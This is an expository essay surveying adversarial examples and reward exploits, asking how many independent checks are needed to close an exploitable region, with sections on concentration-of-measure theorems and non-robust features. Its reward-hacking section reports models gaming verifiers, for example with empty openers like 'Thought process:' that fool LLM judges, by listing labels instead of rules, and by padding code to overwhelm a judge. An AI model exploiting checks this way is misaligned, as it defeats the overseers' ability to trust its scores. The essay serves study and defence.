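# How many independent checks it takes to rule out adversarial examples and reward exploits

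## What adversarial examples and reward exploits have in common

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a photograph of a panda. Well-chosen changes to the pixels, too small for the eye to notice, cause a program that had named the animal correctly to give some other name. Reward exploits arise in training, where developers commonly score an AI system's behaviour and reinforce whatever scores well. A reward exploit is behaviour that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. In both cases, a test that works on ordinary cases gives the wrong result on one that a search has picked out. The obvious remedy is to add more tests, which raises the question of how many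 it would take.

### Misjudged inputs

The simplest setting is a classifier, a function f that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier's input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, to get x′ = x + δ. Most work measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ, so limiting it caps how much each value can change but lets all of them change at once. The limit on the chosen norm, written ε, is called the perturbation budget.

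The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 0.01 gives a perturbation of 0.01 in ℓ∞ and about 3.9 in ℓ2. Shifting a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, so this second change is larger in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2.

Definitions of a misjudgement also differ. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes those in use. Under the prediction-change definition, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently from the original, f(x′) ≠ f(x). Under the error-region definition, the classifier must be wrong about the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′), where c gives the true label. A third definition compares f(x′) with c(x), the true label of the original. The definitions agree when the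 classifier was right about x and the perturbation doesn't change the true label, as is usually the case with photographs and tiny perturbation budgets.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions of an adversarial example can disagree. If a small stroke turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that changes its output to 8 is correct, yet the prediction-change definition counts the altered image as an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that a perfect classifier has no error region, and so has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

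The error-region definition is the right one for a general account of checks, because a bad candidate does its damage by being accepted, whatever it looked like before anyone changed it. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that perturbed inputs usually lack true labels, so the error region can't be measured directly. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point about attacks, where a program can search for inputs that raise a network's error, but a person has to judge whether the result still looks like a panda.

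Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in the leading image networks of the day. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a label of their choosing, and for every image they tried they found one that was hard to see. One network labelled a whole set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". A classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made handwritten digits barely readable, but it was always wrong under chosen perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of the spread. A year later Goodfellow,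 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step that computes how the error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. An ε of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave an image. The paper attributes the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of such networks, whereas some later researchers attribute it to concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any large set.

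### Misjudged behaviour

Outside image recognition, the test is often an automatic verifier or a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to predict how a person would rate a piece of behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by method: some compare a final answer with an answer key, some run the submitted program against unit tests, and some are language models acting as judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to improve reasoning in language models, a response earns its reward when the verifier accepts it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) traces the risk of reward hacking to the gap between what the verifier accepts and what is correct.

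A score of this sort is a proxy that training optimizes in place of the quality the developers want. A reward exploit is a candidate that scores well on the proxy but is bad by the true standard, and reward hacking means finding and using one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea by calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very hard to meet. If the optimizer can choose any randomized policy, a proxy that differs in substance from the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two is constant.

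Some exploits are very simple. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model with a judge, itself a language model, that compared each response with a reference answer. The training collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, yet the judge kept accepting them. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such strings on other judges. Two large open models accepted "Thought process:" 60 to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data brought its acceptance rate for all ten strings close to zero.

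### The common form

The image attack and the collapsed training run have the same four parts. The first is a set of candidates, either all images within the budget or all responses that a model could write. The second is a true standard that makes each candidate good or bad. The third is one or more checks, where a check is any test that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a classifier, a reward model with a pass mark, a unit test or a human rater. A classifier "accepts" an image when it outputs the label the attacker wants. The fourth is a search for a bad candidate that every check accepts. The set of all such candidates is the exploitable region, and its share of all candidates is the exploitable volume.

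Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write this down for a single verifier that never rejects a correct response. The accepted responses A split into the correct ones, G, and the rest, H = A \ G, which they call hacks. With k checks, A becomes the overlap of k accepted sets:

H = (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ) \ G

Training raises the total probability that a response lands in A, and that total is the same however A divides between G and H. Moya and colleagues prove, as a corollary, that no monitor using only the training record can distinguish a verifier that admits hacks from one that admits none. Telling them apart requires another source of truth, such as an audit of accepted responses.

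An adversarial image usually comes from a person searching for a way to cause an error, but reward hacking doesn't need one because ordinary training does the search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a main system whose training objective includes exploiting the helper system that scores it.

Suppose each candidate has two adjustable features, so that we can plot it as a point, and the good candidates fill a disc of radius 1. Each check is a straight line touching the disc. It accepts everything on the disc's side and rejects everything beyond the line. In the drawing below, three checks form a triangle around the disc, o marks good candidates, and x marks bad ones that all three checks accept.

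```
         /\
        /xx\
       /xxxx\
      /oooooo\
     /oooooooo\
    /oooooooooo\
   /oooooooooooo\
  /xxooooooooooxx\
 /xxxxxooooooxxxxx\
 ------------------
```

If the sheet is a square four units on a side, centred on the disc, the base line alone leaves 55% of the sheet exploitable. A second line cuts this to 34% and the third to 13%. Twelve evenly spaced lines leave about half of one percent, in twelve slivers where neighbouring lines meet. No finite number of straight lines eliminates the slivers.

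### Three things called dimension

People on both sides of the dispute appeal to "high dimension", but they do not always mean the same thing. They may mean the number of input coordinates, which is 150,528 for the image above. They may also mean the number of independent directions in which the optimizer can vary a candidate (its degrees of freedom), or the number of separate aspects of quality a candidate must get right. The drawing has two coordinates, the optimizer controls both, and quality depends on only one thing, the distance from the centre.

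In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the number of coordinates from that of the attacker's degrees of freedom. They kept the image size fixed and let the attack alter only a random subset of the coordinates. Success dropped sharply only once the subset fell below about a tenth of the total. They also found that an attacker confined to a quarter of the coordinates needs about four times the ℓ∞ budget, or twice the ℓ2 budget, for the same success. Experiments on image resolution cannot separate the two effects, because extra pixels add both coordinates and attackable directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that attacks get steadily easier as the resolution of the same pictures rises, and they leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible.

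A trained agent can have far fewer degrees of freedom than its reward model's input has coordinates. The reward model may take in a whole screen of pixels, but the agent can affect them only through its controls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that the agent must produce a deceptive input through its environment and cannot write one directly. This gives only partial protection. The same paper reproduces an experiment on Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher predicted scores while its real game score fell sharply.

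Checks are supposed to cover the different aspects of quality, and missing one leaves room for an exploit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that call for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier tested only whether an answer sorted the given trains correctly, not whether it stated a general rule. Models trained on verifiable rewards stopped looking for rules and listed the label of each train instead.

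The two-dimensional drawing also understates how much room the checks leave when the optimizer has more degrees of freedom. Suppose the optimizer has 100 directions, and 200 flat checks, one at each end of every axis, form a box around the ball of good candidates. Every good candidate lies within 1 unit of the centre, but the corners of the box are √100 = 10 units away.

### Small is not the same as empty

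Exploits can always exist and still be extremely rare. Szegedy and colleagues recognized this early on. They conjectured that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, just as the rational numbers take up no length on the number line but appear in every interval of it. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the comparison. They followed single directions away from an image and found long unbroken stretches of error, which suggests broad regions rather than scattered points. This disagreement is about the regions' shape and leaves their size open. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) takes it as known that adversarial examples fill a space of at least two dimensions but make up a negligible fraction of all inputs.

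If a million random tests produce no failures, the exploitable volume is probably below about three in a million, but the exploitable region may or may not be empty. Determining whether it is empty requires either a proof that it is or a search that finds a counterexample.

The number of errors a check makes is also a poor guide to the harm they do once something is optimizing against it. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which flipping the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test from about 76% to 72%. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors give a model no pattern to learn, but it can learn to exploit an error tied to some feature of the response if it produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

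### Two rates

Adding one check sometimes helps a great deal, but the number of checks can overstate how strong a defence is. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test suite for AI agents, describes an agent trained against the suite's verifier. The agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. The hacking stopped after the developers added a single check on style. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, and an attack aimed at the whole group still produced errors on 91.1% of inputs. Combining networks is a weaker barrier than requiring all twelve to accept an input, so this result does not show that unanimous checks would fail.

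*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presents both sides of the dispute. It suggests that combining several rewards may be harder to hack than using one, though some bad behaviours may affect all of them in a correlated way. It also compares hacks to software bugs, and says a workable hack should become more likely as an agent and its available strategies grow more complex.

In the most favourable case, each new check halves the exploitable volume, each new generation of optimizer only doubles its number of random tries, and adding one check per generation keeps the chance of finding an exploit roughly constant. But a check that overlaps with existing ones removes less than half, and an optimizer that gains degrees of freedom can also search new candidates, some of which may be exploits that every existing check accepts. The number of checks needed therefore depends on how much of the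 exploitable region each new check removes, and how much each increase in the optimizer's power adds to that region or brings within reach.

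## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Some researchers trace adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. On their account, a classifier that errs on even a small share of inputs must have an error close to almost every input, whatever its architecture or training. By the same argument, adding checks would shrink the exploitable region, but what remained would still lie close to most ordinary candidates. The argument depends on concentration of measure, and the main dispute is whether it applies to real data.

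### Concentration of measure

On the surface of a ball of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator takes up about 10% of the area in three dimensions and about 97% in 500 dimensions. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates. The squares of all its coordinates must add up to 1, so with 500 coordinates each square averages 1/500 and a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. The same is true for every possible equator, because any point on the surface can serve as the pole.

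Adding every point within 0.1 of the southern hemisphere produces a set that covers 55% of the surface on the globe, but almost 99% in 500 dimensions. Paul Lévy proved that any other set covering half the sphere, however scattered or oddly shaped, covers at least as much after the same enlargement. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the shape of a classifier's mistakes.

For the general definition, write μ(A) for the probability that a random input falls in a set A, and A_ε for the set A together with every point within distance ε of it. The concentration function is

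α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2

α(ε) is the largest fraction of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set covering half of it. On the sphere in n dimensions, α(ε) is less than exp(−(n−1)ε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as n rises.

An error region usually covers much less than half of the space, so the argument needs two enlargements. Suppose the error region E covers slightly more than 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere, and let b be the distance at which α(b) is 1%, about 0.104.

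- Enlarge E by b. If the result still covered less than half the sphere, the points outside it would cover more than half, and all but 1% of the sphere would lie within b of those points. But every point of E is more than b away from them, so E would have to fit inside the missing 1%, and it is too big. The enlarged region therefore covers at least half.
- Enlarge by b again. The region now covers at least half to begin with, so the second enlargement misses at most 1% of the sphere.

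At least 99% of the sphere therefore lies within about 0.21 of an error, although two random points on it are typically 1.41 apart.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved this for every space in which α falls quickly enough. The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it concerns inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It covers spheres, cubes, Gaussian distributions and any input made of many independent parts. By an inequality of Michel Talagrand's, if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs with 10,000 independent coordinates, an attacker who can change 304 of those coordinates can reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. With a million coordinates, the number rises to 3,035, which is 0.3% of the coordinates instead of 3%.

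For inputs with independent parts, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find nearby errors in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The attacks work whenever the initial error rate is not vanishingly small. This is a stronger result than a proof that nearby errors exist, because it means a defender of such inputs can't rely on those errors being too hard to find.

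### The two-spheres experiment

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a problem simple enough to analyse completely. The researchers trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran an attack that moved a point along its own sphere, which kept its true label the same, and stopped at the first error. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors when the researchers repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions.

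Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier on this problem is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance is greatest when all the errors form a single round cap. In 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 thus little more than doubles this limit. Their trained networks came close to the limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

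The same formula limits how far checks could push an exploitable region away. Suppose each of k independent checks halves the region, so it covers 2⁻ᵏ of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, ten checks put it at most 0.14 from a typical point, and forty put it at most 0.32 away. The distance grows roughly as √(k/n), where n is the dimension, so the number of checks has to rise in proportion to the dimension to keep exploits at a fixed distance. This is the strongest form of the geometric case against relying on more checks. It matters most when the attacker has a perturbation budget, since an optimizer that writes a response from scratch doesn't have to stay near a starting point.

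This geometric limit on robustness applies to a classifier that is slightly wrong, but not to one with no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After 50 million examples, it had learned a boundary that separated the spheres perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples. After one million examples, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) later described a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for the two spheres that is nearly perfect, with or without an attack.

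### Classifiers on the unit cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removed that exception and moved from spheres to a setting closer to images. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Each class of images has a probability density on the cube, and U is the maximum of that density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one concentrated in part of it has a larger U.

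The proof begins with a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. All the other labels together then cover at least half. Enlarging that half by an ℓ2 distance ε covers everything except a share of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The points left over are the safe ones, which have the right label and are more than ε from any other label. The class can put at most U times that share of its probability on them. An input from the class therefore has a probability of at least

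1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of being misclassified already or of having a differently labelled point within ε. (The published theorem has 2πε² in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the paper's own proof.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.0432/6.28, or about 99.3%. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and two random points in a cube of that dimension are about 22.6 apart. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.018, which is fewer than five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The bound does not depend on the dimension n, so ε = 1 is enough in a cube of any dimension, and the change per pixel shrinks as images get larger.

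The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes, because the theorem's definition of an adversarial example compares the new label with the true label of the original input. A perturbation that turns one kind of object into another therefore counts. The theorem covers every way of labelling the cube, including the way people label it. If photographs filled the cube evenly, perturbations of length 1 could change people's labels for nearly all photographs in at least one class. Human vision is not that fragile, which suggests that photographs do not fill the cube evenly. Indeed, an image drawn uniformly at random from the cube looks like television static.

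The bound is very sensitive to this. If U grows with dimension as exp(0.01n), it is about 22 trillion in 3,072 dimensions, and the bound stays below zero, where it gives no information, until ε is about 3. For the 150,528-value images that many networks use, it gives none until ε is about 22. In both cases the change per value is about 0.055, so the required perturbation no longer becomes less visible as images grow. Very little crowding produces such densities. A class spread evenly over 99% of the range of each coordinate occupies 0.99ⁿ of the cube, so its density is about exp(0.01n).

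However, a bound below zero doesn't make a classifier safe. If every class sat in the same smaller box, one could apply the theorem with that box as the whole space and get nearly the original result. A classifier can avoid this result only if the classes are concentrated in different places.

Shafahi and colleagues recognized how much depends on U, and concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension. They enlarged MNIST's handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling an image's width this way exactly doubles the ℓ2 perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand. The image's ℓ2 norm also doubles, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Ordinary networks still became far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. Adversarial training,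 in which a network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones, brought the results into line with the theorem. Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The photographs were much easier to attack, though both kinds of image had almost the same number of values (3,136 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs).

Their theorem assumes that the classifier labels every point of the cube. One escape they list is to let the classifier answer "don't know", which can leave most of the cube unlabelled. An attacker who pushes an image out of its class may then get a refusal instead of a wrong label. The image still doesn't get its correct label, but if a set of checks rejects whatever it does not recognize, a refusal keeps the attacker's input from being accepted.

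### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They assume inputs within a ball of radius 1 and count a classifier as robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, no perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε makes it give the wrong label. They prove that if such a classifier exists, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, every class must satisfy a similar bound, with a somewhat smaller guaranteed share of its probability in the set. They call such data concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, an effect that is strongest for data spread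 evenly over a space, nearly the opposite of localized data.

The proof relies on the fact that little of a high-dimensional region's volume lies far from its edge. A point is safe only if it is more than ε from the edge of the region with its label, so the safe points are those left after removing an outer layer of thickness ε. Removing a layer of 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its volume, or about 0.003%. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a result about the volumes of combined shapes, extends this to regions of any shape. The classifier is robust only if nearly all the data lie in the small volume that remains.

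Localization is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. All but a small share δ of each class's probability must lie in its own set, and at most a small share γ may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier that fails under perturbations of size ε with probability at most δ + γ. In the simplest case, it assigns each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set.

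They give an example on the sphere where the earlier theorem fails completely. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen pole and becomes so dense towards the pole that U is infinite. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut between the two is robust in any number of dimensions. The first class's distances from the pole are evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so a perturbation of 0.01 can move only the tenth of that class nearest the cut across it. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, far from the cut.

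The inevitability theorems remain correct for data that are sufficiently spread out. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists when the two conditions hold, but they don't show how to build one for photographs, and finding it could be computationally infeasible. They take the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural images satisfy such conditions. That is suggestive, but human vision isn't perfectly robust, and measurements on real images are better evidence.

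### Measuring concentration in image sets

To measure concentration in a real image set, one can search for an error region that holds at least a given share of the images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. For classifiers with that error rate, the error-region theorem can't guarantee a higher rate of adversarial examples than the share of images within ε of the best such region. Finding a region with few images within ε therefore limits how much of the problem geometry can explain.

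*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched several standard image sets for error regions that grow as little as possible when nearby images are included. It covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one such region held 5.94% of test images and grew to only 18.13%. A leading adversarially trained network of the time misjudged 12.70% of ordinary test images and 52.96% under attack. A region with an error rate closer to the network's, 14.22%, still grew to only 29.21%. The rest of the network's increase in errors under attack must come from where its errors lie, since a similar share of errors arranged differently would be near far fewer images. On MNIST digits, the gap between the expanded region and the attacked network was small, 8.28% against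 10.70%, so geometry remained a plausible explanation there.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found regions that grow far more slowly. They searched among half-spaces (all points on one side of a flat cut) because these are the slowest-growing sets for standard Gaussian data. On artificial Gaussian data, where theory puts the smallest enlarged region at 84.13%, their method found one of 84.18%. Every region the older method found there grew to cover all the data. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 8/255, a region holding 5.22% of the images grew to 6.28%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, one grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. This removes the earlier sign that geometry might explain the results on digits.

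Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the weakness of existing classifiers on these image sets. Their results support this for the theorem that starts from an error region, but they don't show that a practical classifier could reach 6.28%. Defining a classifier that errs exactly on the chosen region requires the true label of every image outside it, and no one has shown that a network could learn such a classifier. The images were also at most 32 pixels across, which leaves open whether larger ones behave differently.

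### The same pictures at different resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied the effect of image size. Sets of small and large images usually differ in subject matter as well as dimension, so they shrank the same pictures to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which range from 12,288 to 480,000 values per picture. The pictures came from three sets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 artificial images that a classifier must trace to one of ten image generators.

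At each resolution they trained four kinds of network in four ways: on clean images, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of each input, and with a program that removes noise from each input. This produced 192 models. They attacked each one by following the gradient of its error in small steps until the label changed, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value. Their main measure is the change needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

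They first tested whether the classes are localized. For each class they drew the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. If λ stays above zero as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially, as the condition of Pal and colleagues requires. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so they limited it to resolutions from 32 to 96 pixels and used flips, rotations, crops and similar edits to produce at least 30,000 images per class.

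The average λ rose with resolution in all three sets. For VegSeed it went from 0.80 to 2.91, so the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The box around a single class was also much smaller than the box around the whole set, especially at higher resolution. This matters because the theorem would still hold almost unchanged if all the classes filled the same small box, as with the slightly smaller cube above.

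The exact values of λ are uncertain. At 96 pixels an image has 27,648 values, so there were hardly more images than dimensions, and many of those images were edited copies of one another. Both facts make the shortest sides of the box look shorter than they are, which could account for part of the rise in λ. This error hardly matters, though, because successful attacks are far smaller than the changes the theorem covers. With a class confined to its box, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if π times the mean squared change exceeds λ. Successful attacks typically had a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less. Even the smallest average λ, 0.80, would require about 0.25, or a typical change of half the full range of every pixel, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey.

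The theorem therefore predicts nothing about these images, but they became easier to attack as resolution rose. The table gives results for the most robust of the 16 models at each resolution. The last column compares the mean squared change in a targeted attack, where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, with that in an attack that accepts any wrong label.

| Image set | Average λ, 32 → 96 pixels | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 change, 64 → 400 pixels | Targeted ÷ untargeted, 64 → 400 pixels |
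|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 → 2.91 | 0.000667 → 0.000043 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 → 2.27 | 0.000315 → 0.000057 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 3.6 → 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 → 2.70 | 0.000071 → 0.000003 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 3.5 → 3.9 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and more than 20 for ResynthDB. The total ℓ2 change rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, because there were 39 times as many values to alter. The ℓ2 length of an image rose more, by a factor of 6.25 between the 64-pixel and 400-pixel versions. If the extra pixels had only repeated the old ones, as in the enlarged digits, the best possible classifier would have withstood a total ℓ2 change 6.25 times as large.

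So either the finer detail makes the task itself more fragile, or the networks fall further short of the best possible classifier as resolution rises, or both. Fine detail could supply more non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The effect was largest for ResynthDB, where telling the generators apart may depend on faint traces, which fits this explanation. The results are equally consistent with weaker training at high resolution. Shafahi and colleagues saw something similar when ordinary networks did worse on enlarged digits for no fundamental reason. The best of 16 models is also weak evidence about the best possible classifier, which is what an inevitability theorem concerns.

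Fooling checks is more like a targeted attack than an untargeted one, because the attacker needs one specific result, acceptance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that choosing the label adds little to the required perturbation when the data are spread out and every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube. They first enlarge the target region until it covers half of the cube, then apply the usual argument. The enlargement adds about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to the perturbation. For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, this is about 1.5 in any dimension, which is negligible compared with the size of a large image. But if each new check halved the accepted region, V₀ would shrink, and the extra distance would grow with the square root of the number of checks.

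Real images violate this theorem's assumptions as well, so the measurements are more informative than the proof. Reaching a chosen label took more mean squared change than an untargeted attack, but the difference fell substantially between 64 and 400 pixels in all three sets. The ratio of targeted to untargeted change also fell for VegSeed and Food-30, but not for ResynthDB, where the perturbations at 400 pixels were so small that the researchers suspect numerical noise. The hardest label to reach took about three to six and a half times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, depending on the set and resolution, which means the perturbation was at most about two and a half times as long. The researchers found no pair of labels between which an attack was practically impossible.

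## The view that models rely on predictive but fragile features

The geometric theorems don't explain why a trained network makes the errors it does. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the errors come from patterns in the training images that predict the label well, but that people don't notice and a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can change its prediction by reversing them. More recent work looks for the cause in how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. On either account, separately trained models should tend to share weaknesses, so one model may not catch another's mistakes.

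### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks, rescaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Writing E for the average over the data, Ilyas and colleagues define three properties:

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, meaning that it correlates with the label.
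- A useful feature is robust if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget. It still correlates with the label after the attacker has done the worst possible damage.
- A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 satisfies that condition, so an attacker can make the correlation negative.

For example, suppose an image has 3,072 values, and each equals 0.05y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single value has the same sign as the label y only 52% of the time, but the sum of all the values does 99.7% of the time. This sum is a feature whose correlation with the label is 0.94. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.1 in the wrong direction, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the correlation becomes −0.94 and the sum has the wrong sign 99.7% of the time.

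A classifier in this framework adds up weighted features and outputs the sign of the total. Standard training gives weight to any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training measures the error after the worst perturbation, so it penalizes reliance on non-robust features.

Giving up those features can reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions, where the most accurate classifier puts heavy weight on directions in which the data vary little. Suppose one coordinate averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first alone gives 84% accuracy, and the two together give 98.7%. But the best combination weights the second coordinate 40 times as heavily as the first, so changing it by 0.13 can reverse a typical answer. Reversing a typical answer based on the first coordinate alone takes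 a change of 1. The trade-off doesn't always arise. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, while standard training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

### Two altered training sets

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. For each training image x, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to x. They gave the result x's label, which had no connection with anything left over from the random image. They then trained a standard network on these images, without any attacks, and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place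 of the adversarially trained one. The table gives the test accuracies, with ℓ2 budgets.

| Training method and images | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

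Standard training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain the right features. This counts against any theory that attributes vulnerability to the training method or the architecture alone. The new network was still much less robust than the one used to make its training images. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and real photographs, since the new network withstood 62.49% of attacks at ε = 0.25 on rebuilt test images.

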